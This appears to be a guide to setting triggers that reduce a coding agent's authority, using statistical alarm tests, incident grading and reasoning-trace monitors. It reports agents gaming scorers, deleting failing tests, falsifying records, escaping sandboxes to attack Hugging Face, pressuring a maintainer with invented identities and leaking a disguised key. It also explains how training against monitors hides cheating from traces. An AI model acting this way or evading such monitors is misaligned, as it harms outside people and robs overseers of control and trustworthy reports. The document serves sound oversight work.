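Some tests keep their false-alarm limit no matter how often people look at the results or when they decide to stop. One of them is based on the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose the company tolerates ordinary failures, meaning merges that engineers must undo, in 0.1% of tasks, and fears that the rate has risen to 1%. The company keeps a running score that starts at 1 and measures how many times as likely the results are at a 1% failure rate as at 0.1%.

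A failure is ten times as likely at a 1% failure rate as at 0.1%, so each failure multiplies the score by 10. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The company raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the agent first fails at task 60, the score jumps from 0.59 to 5.9, then falls to 2.6 by task 149. A second failure at task 150 raises it to 26 and sets off the alarm. If the second failure came at task 300 instead, the score would reach only 6.7.

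The alarm level of 20 comes from treating the score as a gambler's money. At the tolerated rate, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991, which is exactly 1 before rounding, so the game is fair. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding $20. The probability of a false alarm therefore never exceeds 5%, even if the company checks after every task for years. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule that an alarm at 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that the tasks don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of failure on the next task, given everything so far, never exceeds the tolerated rate.

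Detection time depends on how fast the evidence grows. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates it by dividing the logarithm of the alarm level by the average evidence per observation. If the agent fails 1% of tasks from the start, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.014 per task. An alarm level of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so the alarm takes about 213 tasks, or roughly five hours.

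However, good past performance delays the alarm. The score keeps shrinking while the agent performs well, so if the agent later gets worse, the score has to rise further to reach the alarm level. After ten days at the tolerated rate, the alarm would sound only after about 5,000 tasks at the feared rate, which means five days and some 50 failures.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes this memory. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying, so each failure adds 2.30 to a running sum and each success subtracts 0.009. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the test resets it to zero. In symbols, the sum after task *i* is

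*S<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *Z<sub>i</sub>*),

where *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the evidence from task *i*, and the alarm sounds when *S<sub>i</sub>* reaches a threshold *h*. As *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains, the reset means that evidence of a change can start to accumulate at once, without first cancelling a negative balance.

Because the test keeps starting afresh, it will eventually raise a false alarm. The company controls the average time until that happens, called the average run length. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives *e* to the power *h* as a lower bound for this average. Setting *h* to 11.5 makes the average at least 100,000 tasks (100 days). If the sum starts at zero, eight failures within 771 tasks would then set off the alarm. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, the average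 delay is about 820 tasks, or a little under 20 hours, even after months of good performance. Moustakides proved in 1986 that when the failure rates before and after the change are known, no test with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

The company has to guess the feared rate, though, and a wrong guess can delay the alarm. With these settings, the sum tends to rise only if the agent fails more than about once in 255 tasks, or 0.39% of the time. If the agent's failure rate rises to 0.3%, three times what the company tolerates, the sum still tends to fall. *Many Steps into One* shows that the test will eventually alarm even then, but the delay can be very long. One remedy is to divide the gambler's starting money among many possible feared rates, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* does for the fair-game test.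 The test then responds to any of these rates, though a little more slowly than if the company had guessed right.

Trials on real models have been disappointing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cumulative-sum detector that its developers tuned on one language model and applied unchanged to two others. Within 33 turns, it caught 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations on one of these and 1 of 18 on the other.

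More general versions, such as the one in *E-detectors* (2022), keep their false-alarm guarantee without assuming that observations are independent. But the guarantee still applies only to streams that fit the test's description of normal, and real streams may not. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran such detectors on real forecasting data, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The damage in that study came from the response the alarms triggered. Before connecting any of these tests to the maintenance agent's permissions, the company should run it on ordinary work for some weeks and count the alarms.

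### What a clean record proves

A record without failures limits how high the failure rate can be. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent tasks all succeed is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*, which is close to *e* to the power −*rn* when *r* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *rn* reaches 3.0. Any rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean tasks, which is a month of the agent's work. A similar calculation can help set how many clean tasks an agent should complete before it regains lost authority.

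The rule is easy to misuse when tasks resemble each other. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models with the classifier switched on. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the testers used 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, *n* is closer to 72 and the bound is closer to 4%. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an earlier model, so neither bound applies to attacks designed for the newer models.

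"Clean" must also mean that someone would have noticed a failure. If the company's checks find only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Doubt or demonstrated failure

People disagree about whether an agent should lose its authority because of doubt alone or only after it has been shown to fail.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that doubt about an agent's safety is enough reason to restrict it. Their rule lets an agent act only if its estimated ability to act correctly exceeds, by some margin, an upper estimate of the risk its overseers cannot see. This hidden risk includes gradual changes in behaviour and patterns that no single action reveals, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. They point out that a system that doesn't estimate this risk is in effect setting it to zero. The argument is strongest for rare and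 serious failures, because a company that waits for proof that its agent can wipe a customer database will have that proof only after a customer has lost data. A company may also have good reason for doubt without any failure, as with Shajari's trading agent, whose test results stopped applying when the market changed.

Marín and Chaudhary have not tested their system empirically. They say they would rather overestimate risk and accept some false alarms, but the penalties from which their system learns its alarm thresholds are higher for a false alarm (2.0) than for a miss (1.0). Using these penalties as *C* and *L* in the decision rule means acting only when a problem is more than 67% likely.

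The case for waiting is that doubts arise easily and acting on them is disruptive. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do not oppose acting on drift. But when they simulated 17 agents, a common way of calibrating a drift monitor flagged roughly 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier, purely because of how it divided its samples. They corrected the calibration and added a two-stage response so that one unusual reading would not trigger an irreversible action. People also get rid of controls that interrupt them too often, so a trigger that fires on every doubt may end up protecting nobody. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

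The decision rule resolves part of this dispute. The threshold for *p* should be low, so that doubt is enough to act on, when the response takes little effort, such as having an engineer read one change, and the possible loss is large. It should be high enough to require strong evidence when the response is burdensome and the loss is moderate.

People can still disagree about which number to use for *p* when there is little data. Suppose the agent has completed 1,000 clean tasks in a new programming language. The 3/*n* rule bounds its failure rate at 0.3%, and holding a change is worthwhile if the rate is above 0.1%. A cautious company uses the bound and keeps reading every change. Its critic puts the rate below 0.1% because the agent has not failed once, and would let the agent merge its changes. The dispute ends after 3,000 clean tasks, when the bound also reaches 0.1%.

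The cautious position seems better for checks as small and quick as this one, since the company can settle the question with only three days of review (about 500 hours). That position becomes much harder to maintain as the possible loss grows. If a failure could destroy 10,000 times what a review costs, the bound has to fall to 0.01%, and engineers must read 30,000 changes, which takes 5,000 hours, before the agent may merge one unread. A company that can't spare those hours has to decide whether to let the agent do that kind of work at all.

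## Alignment failures shown in behaviour

When an engineer has to undo one of the maintenance agent's merges, the company learns that the change was bad but not why the agent made it. The reason affects how much authority the agent should keep. If the agent is only poor at handling dates, engineers can limit their review to its work on dates. If it makes unfinished work look finished, it could do so in any task, and the record used to justify letting it merge changes becomes doubtful too.

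### Telling an alignment failure from a mistake

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass. It may have wrongly judged the test obsolete, which would be a failure of skill. An engineer may have told it to get the tests passing "whatever it takes", which would be a faulty instruction. The test may need a database the agent cannot reach, so no honest repair could succeed. Or the agent may have recognised that the test was sound and deleted it to get a clean result, which would be an alignment failure.

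The company can investigate by changing one thing at a time. It might run the original task 20 times, then 20 times with a clearer instruction, then 20 times with the database connected, and compare how often the agent deletes the test. It can also ask the agent, in a separate session, whether the test is obsolete. If the agent answers correctly, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The company can also check the direction of the errors. A confused agent should sometimes make its results look worse than they are, whereas the errors of an agent that pursues clean results will nearly always make them look better.

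Such experiments take time and may be inconclusive. If the agent deletes nothing in 20 runs, its deletion rate could still be as high as 15% by the 3/*n* rule. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

An incident can also have more than one explanation. A missing database explains why the agent was stuck, but a stuck agent can stop and say so. If it instead does something it had good reason to think its principals would not want, that is an alignment failure, even if the company's mistake led to it.

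### The Hugging Face incident

A large incident in July 2026 involved both faulty tasks and an alignment failure. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. Instead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

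OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were mostly looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They expected it to check how they had obtained the data, which OpenAI's version did not do, so they kept going even after working out the right answer.

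The tasks were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. But neither a misunderstanding nor a lack of skill explains why agents joined the attack. The instructions specified the only acceptable approach, and Wijk and colleagues found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. Other agents read the same messages and refused.

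The Indian Express reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't take such incidents as proof that humans are losing control of AI. They point out that the agents were still trying to complete the tasks OpenAI had given them, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence of agents with persistent goals of their own. Even if all of this is true, the attack can still be called an alignment failure, because OpenAI wanted to measure a skill and the agents pursued a passing score in a way that harmed other people. That behaviour is enough to to justify a trigger, without any stronger claim about the agents' motives.

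The investigators' account covers little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and they could not question the research model. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Since that model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July and published its findings 36 days later, on 26 August. In that time the maintenance agent would do 36,000 tasks. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would trace the behaviour to its origins in training and check whether the developer's remedy would work. A company that waits for a diagnosis before reducing an agent's authority may leave that authority in place for just as long.

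OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for its most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At its usual pace, the maintenance agent could complete about 21 tasks in that time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted almost as fast in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an alert showed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, long before they could explain the agents' behaviour.

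The cause matters more for the next step. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic interruptions that people can quickly reset. An adversarial system may adapt to people's responses, so the response has to escalate and stay in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, but the distinction is also useful to the maintenance company. The company can stop all merging in either case. If a missing database turns out to be the whole cause, merging can resume once someone connects it. If the agent deliberately hid its work, connecting the database is not enough to make resuming safe.

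On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software packages. The security team opened an incident the next day. In this first response, it closed a known route of attack, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which also erased an earlier message board. Evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The team had dealt with the security flaws it knew about, but the agents still tended to look for others. Gruetzemacher warns of this pattern, in which people relax containment before they have removed the threat and so return to the conditions they started from.

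### Grading what the agent did

Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). Their lowest grade, deviation, covers every event too small to count as national in the US government's risk assessment. Nearly everything the maintenance agent could do would fall into that grade, so the company needs a finer scale. The company could grade each act by how much harm it could do, whether anyone can undo it, whether it broke an explicit limit, whether the agent hid it, and whether it has happened before.

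| Grade | What the agent did | Example | What fires the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something unwanted but nearly harmless and easy to undo; it broke no explicit limit and hid nothing | Rewrites nearby code that nobody asked it to change, and lists this in its summary | A rate, such as more than ten cases in 1,000 tasks: engineers review that kind of change |
| 2 | Broke an explicit limit, or caused harm that takes hours to undo, but hid nothing | Deletes a failing test against instructions, and says so | One event: all changes go to review while engineers examine earlier merges |
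| 3 | Hid what it did, or affected people or systems outside its task | Deletes a failing test and reports that it passed | One event: the agent may only propose changes |
| 4 | Risked serious harm that nobody can undo, or interfered with the controls on it | Uses a password it was never given and deletes customer records | One event: every copy stops |

Repeating an act moves it up the scale. If the agent deletes another test after engineers have fixed what they thought was the cause, the second deletion counts as grade 3 because it suggests their diagnosis was wrong.

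Whether to act on the first event or wait for several depends largely on how often a well-aligned agent would do the same thing. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is badly aligned. If a well-aligned agent rewrites unrelated code in one task in 200 and a badly aligned one does so in one in 100, a single case doubles the odds of bad alignment, raising the probability to about 2%. If a well-aligned agent misreports a deleted test in one task in 10,000 and a badly aligned one does so in one in 100, a single case multiplies the odds by 100, raising the probability to about 50%. It would take about seven cases of needless rewriting to reach the same probability, and more if the company also counted the tasks without any as evidence of good alignment. Grade 4 doesn't depend on this calculation, because the possible loss is so large that even a small probability justifies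 stopping.

Concealment raises the grade even if the hidden act was trivial, because engineers rely on the agent's record to judge its other actions. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of that record. The falsifications were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. On a larger scale, the same kind of falsification could also mislead people.

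The company has to define concealment by something it can observe. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher cited by The Indian Express, objects that words such as "deceptive" can assume intentions that the behaviour does not establish. A workable definition of concealment is a report by the agent that contradicts the record. A report that merely lacks support should not count. Khan and Kumar K S found no recorded verification for more than half of the items that coding agents had marked as complete, so a trigger that treated each of these as concealment would fire constantly.

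ITWeb describes two OpenAI cases that show how the scale would apply in practice. In one, agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms in 53 instances. The first upload would have been at least grade 3, because an upload affects people outside the task and may be irreversible. In the other, an agent trying to obtain another team's work published a secret access key, which it disguised to get past security controls. This would be grade 4, whether or not anyone used the key.

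### What 122 runs can tell

AISI's tests give an estimate of how often such failures happen under one set of conditions. The institute ran a simulated network attack 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

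Failures occurred in ten of the 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 4% to 15%. The real uncertainty is greater because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so some failures helped to cause others. The 19 actions are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because most of them were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

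The average also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, a rate of 21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. A company that uses one of these models should start from the figure for that model.

These rates do not predict what the models would do in ordinary work. AISI chose permissive conditions to measure the most the models could do. The task was hard, and nobody had told the agents to leave outside people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. All of this probably raised the rate, although agents with correct instructions also overstepped. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agents believed the exercise was fictional.

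The rate in ordinary work may well be far lower than in AISI's tests. But even at a hundredth of the average rate in those tests, the maintenance agent would overstep in about four tasks every five days.

### From one copy to all

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they start with the same tendencies. Any differences in what they do come from their instructions, their tools, what they have read and chance. If one copy of the maintenance agent hides a deleted test, any other copy in the same situation would have been about as likely to do it. Among human engineers, one person hiding a mistake is only weak evidence that a colleague would. A trigger that reduced the authority of only the copy that was caught would therefore leave almost all of the problem in place.

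The company should also count failures across all copies. Suppose it expands to 50 copies that each do 1,000 tasks a day, and each hides something once in 10,000 tasks. An engineer watching one copy would see one case every ten days, while the company would have five a day.

The Hugging Face incident supports this inference but also shows its limits. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. They influenced one another, so they are not 533 independent pieces of evidence, but the tendency was clearly not confined to a few unusual copies. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these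 tests. A failure in one copy is therefore the strongest evidence about copies with similar instructions, tools and tasks. For other copies, the company can assume that they share the tendency until tests under their own conditions suggest otherwise.

OpenAI therefore encrypted the research model's weights and barred even its own researchers from using them, but kept GPT-5.6 Sol in use. The public version of Sol had safeguards that the July tests had lacked.

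The same reasoning applies before a model is released. ITWeb reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after tests indicated that it could reach a critical level of cyber capability. That finding concerned the model's capability rather than its alignment, but it also applied to every copy. An alignment failure in a test copy would be a similar reason to hold back the whole model, because a release puts many copies with the same weights into use at once.

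### Near misses and incident reports

A near miss is an act that could have done harm but did not, because of luck or because someone was alert. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. One example is the malicious code, which ended as a rejected contribution to a software project. The company should grade an act by what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, not by its outcome, since the next reviewer may be tired or in a hurry.

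Near misses can also give early warning. In OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and one gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how much this activity mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI notes that they are easier to recognise in hindsight. A written scale would have made them harder to overlook. Unauthorised internet access breaks an explicit limit and reaches outside the task, so it would have been grade 3 the first time, even if nobody yet understood what the agents were doing.

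The company can learn what else to look for from other organisations' reports. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions of files and databases and interference with shutdown controls. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for publishing more. The company can check whether any row of its trigger table would have caught each new case, and add one if not.

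These reports are much less useful for choosing alarm levels, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The totals also depend on who was looking and what they counted as one incident. For example, OpenAI's 53 image uploads outnumber all the entries in the Vienna database. Developers also have some influence over what becomes public. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

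The company can work out how often things go wrong if its log also records how many tasks the agent did. For example, three near misses of grade 2 or above in a month of 30,000 tasks give a rate of one in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. This estimate is rough, but if the next version of the model produced 15 in a similar month, the company could be fairly sure that something had changed.

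## Warning signs in the system's reasoning

An agent that intends to split a risky change into harmless-looking pieces may write out the plan before it merges the first piece. A company that reads reasoning traces can stop that merge, whereas one that watches only behaviour has to wait until a piece causes trouble or an engineer notices the pattern. Traces are weaker evidence than behaviour, though, because an agent may not act on everything it considers, and its trace may leave out some of what it does.

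### Four patterns and the innocent text that resembles them

Four patterns are common proposals for triggers. The quotations in this table are invented, as if from the maintenance agent's traces.

| Pattern | Concerning text | Innocent text that resembles it | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to deceive | "If I split this into three changes, none of them will need a security review." | "I'll split this into three changes so that they are easier to review." | Whether the plan leaves reviewers knowing less |
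| Weighing whether anyone is watching | "Nobody reads merges at night, so I can skip the slow tests." | "These customer records look fake, so this may be a practice task." | Whether the agent behaves differently as a result |
| Arguing that a limit does not apply | "The rule against deleting tests can't have been meant for tests this old." | "The rule covers the payment code, and this file is in the documentation." | Whether the written rule supports the argument, and whether the agent asks when it is unclear |
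| Seeking access the task does not need | "The deployment password may be useful later, so I'll copy it." | "The build fails because I can't read the package store. I'll request access." | Whether the task needs the access, and whether the agent asks for it |

A search for words such as "split" or "password" would flag both columns, so the monitor has to work out what the agent does with the idea. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues offer one way to do this in *SEABENCH* (2026), a set of tests for agents that modify themselves. They had a model mark each risk in a trace, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, and check whether the agent dropped it or carried it into its plan. A correction counted only for the risk it addressed.

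The second pattern can matter even when the agent does nothing wrong. If the maintenance agent correctly guesses that a task is a test and then behaves perfectly, the company has no reason to punish it but does have reason to give the test result less weight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting when a model suspects a test among the uses of reading traces, along with finding broken tests.

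### A second model that reads the trace

Developers usually monitor traces with another language model. They give it the task, the trace, often the agent's actions, and a description of what to flag, and it returns a verdict or a score. According to Korbak and colleagues, most past work used a monitor less capable than the agent and gave it instructions but no special training.

Monitoring reasoning traces can work because the signs of misbehaviour in them are often surprisingly explicit. Korbak and colleagues quote traces containing phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". They cite Baker and colleagues (March 2025), among others, to support the view that a monitor that reads the trace could catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that sees only actions.

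METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* describes a test of such a monitor. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) The researchers gave three models mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Using it stood in for the kind of reasoning an overseer would want to catch. For comparison, the researchers collected honest solutions to problems the models could sometimes solve unaided. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue.

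The monitor caught 99.7% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, with false alarms on 0.05% of honest solutions, when METR tested it on the examples used to develop its instructions. On new examples, it caught 99.3%, but false alarms rose to 3.8%. The maintenance company should expect similarly worse results on new traces if it tunes a monitor on last month's. With 1,000 sound tasks a day, a 0.05% rate would produce one false alarm every two days. A 3.8% rate would produce 38 a day, which would take more than six hours to read at ten minutes each.

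METR's task was also easier than the company's in one respect, because a correct answer to a problem beyond the model's ability looks suspicious whatever the trace contains. Monitors do worse in harder settings. A trace monitor built by Das and colleagues caught 70.9% of harmful outputs from self-modifying agents and raised false alarms on 9.7% of safe traces.

A company that rents its model may not get the reasoning trace. Das and colleagues had to leave Grok 4.3 out of their trace analysis because its developer encrypts the raw reasoning and provides a summary that mostly restates the task. GPT-5.6 Luna provided only short summaries. If a trigger depends on reading the agent's plans, the company needs a contract that lets it, or someone it trusts, read them.

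### What the trace can leave out

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text in small units called tokens. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To send a result back to the first layer, the model has to write a token and read it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the model's written reasoning at some point. A short series can fit inside the stack without appearing in the text.

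A model's necessity to think aloud is different from its propensity to do so. A model that cannot complete a task without writing down its intermediate steps has to put something in its reasoning trace, although people may not understand it. A model that could do the task silently may still write down its reasoning out of habit, but that habit can change.

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier work by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights over 41,832 runs and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted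 the rate better than size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%), followed by hints that encouraged them to agree with the user (53.9%).

In Young's study, a rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning text but only 28.6% of the final answers. An overseer who reads only the agent's final answer would therefore miss most of them. The exact percentages are uncertain, since Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

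These results, which look bad for trace monitoring, came from very simple hints. A model can use a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything. METR therefore wrote clues of varying difficulty, some of which a model could use only after working through them in text. In 21,272 runs with those harder clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models nearly always wrote out the working, though they did not always admit to using a clue. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

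Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found much the same in 11 models. When given simple hints, the models silently followed them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they would have chosen the same answers by chance. When the hint required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points. GPT-5.5 had the largest excess on simple hints, but outsiders see only a summary of its reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.

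As models improve, they can also do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing anything down, while most of the other models could not. When the models could have followed a hint silently, they usually wrote out their reasoning anyway. Dhoot and Hao point out that the models didn't need to do this, so they might stop if trained against a monitor.

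Researchers also dispute whether omitting a hint makes a trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the trace may just be incomplete, since a short text cannot record everything that happened in the network. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful traces counted as faithful by other measures, and in some settings, letting models write more raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90%. This is a fair defence of the models' candour, but it does little to make a trigger based on traces more reliable, because a monitor cannot flag what a trace leaves out, whatever the reason for the omission.

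*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint can also covertly influence a model's reasoning by biasing a series of minor choices, each of which looks plausible as written. The essay argues that such nudging might produce some harmful behaviour but would not support complex scheming, because a model needs to write down its plans for that.

If that is right, the maintenance company should expect its monitor to be better at catching failures that take planning. Splitting one change across three merges, with a cover story for each, takes planning that will probably appear in the trace. Deleting an inconvenient test takes one line and almost no thought, so the trace may not show it. The company therefore needs the program that compares tests before and after each change, even if the trace looks clean.

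A flagged reasoning trace can therefore be a reason to reduce a system's authority, but the absence of flags is a poor reason to increase it. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a model can be misaligned with no visible sign of it.

### When training penalises a flagged thought

Penalizing a model for bad thoughts during training can teach it to leave them out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever preceded a high score more likely. Suppose an attempt gains 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point for a flagged thought. Honest repairs succeed 60% of the time, so they average 0.6 points. Deleting the test scores 0 if the model first writes "I'll delete the test", but 1 if it writes nothing, so training favors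 deleting the test silently.

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than openly planned cheating, but cheating without stating the plan earns the most. Training can therefore remove the stated plan from the reasoning while the cheating continues, and the monitor's results will then appear to improve. Korbak and colleagues, citing Baker and colleagues, warn that training directly on the reasoning trace may make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches decisions.

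For this reason, developers try to keep traces away from the grader, so that it scores only what the model finally does, but they don't always succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it after building a program to search past training runs for graded traces.

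To check whether the mistake had done any damage, OpenAI used a monitorability score from its earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found no major fault with the score and accepted that the training had probably done little harm, but did not consider a stable score conclusive.

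The affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review gives a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in 1,000 of those attempts and the grader marked it down. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before, and the score would not change. The reviewer thought this sort of suppression unlikely, putting the chance at perhaps 3%, and added that a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging act. The developer would, however, lose the occasional early admission that something was wrong.

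Training can still affect a model's reasoning traces when the grader doesn't see them. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give respectable answers can make its reasoning look more respectable too. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's outputs may also pass on the older model's habit of leaving things out. The Redwood reviewer thinks these effects may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading of the traces. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend a permanent ban on supervising the reasoning, because such supervision might improve alignment enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

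Monitorability can change from one model to the next, so the company should measure it again after each update. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same result). Several leading models scored well, though the measure does not test a model that is trying to evade its monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If coverage fell after an update to the maintenance agent, the company should rely less on its trace monitor and might require review of the kinds of change that only that monitor had been checking.

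The company can also create the harmful pressure itself. If it uses flagged tasks to fine-tune the agent, it is penalising flagged thoughts, even if nobody describes it that way. It should keep the traces from those tasks out of training data and use them only to decide what the agent may do.

### Probes on the model's internal activations

A probe looks for signs of deception inside the network instead of in the text. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, then

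score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

A high score means the activations resemble those the probe's builders collected from deceptive examples. Calculating the score takes far less compute than running a second language model.

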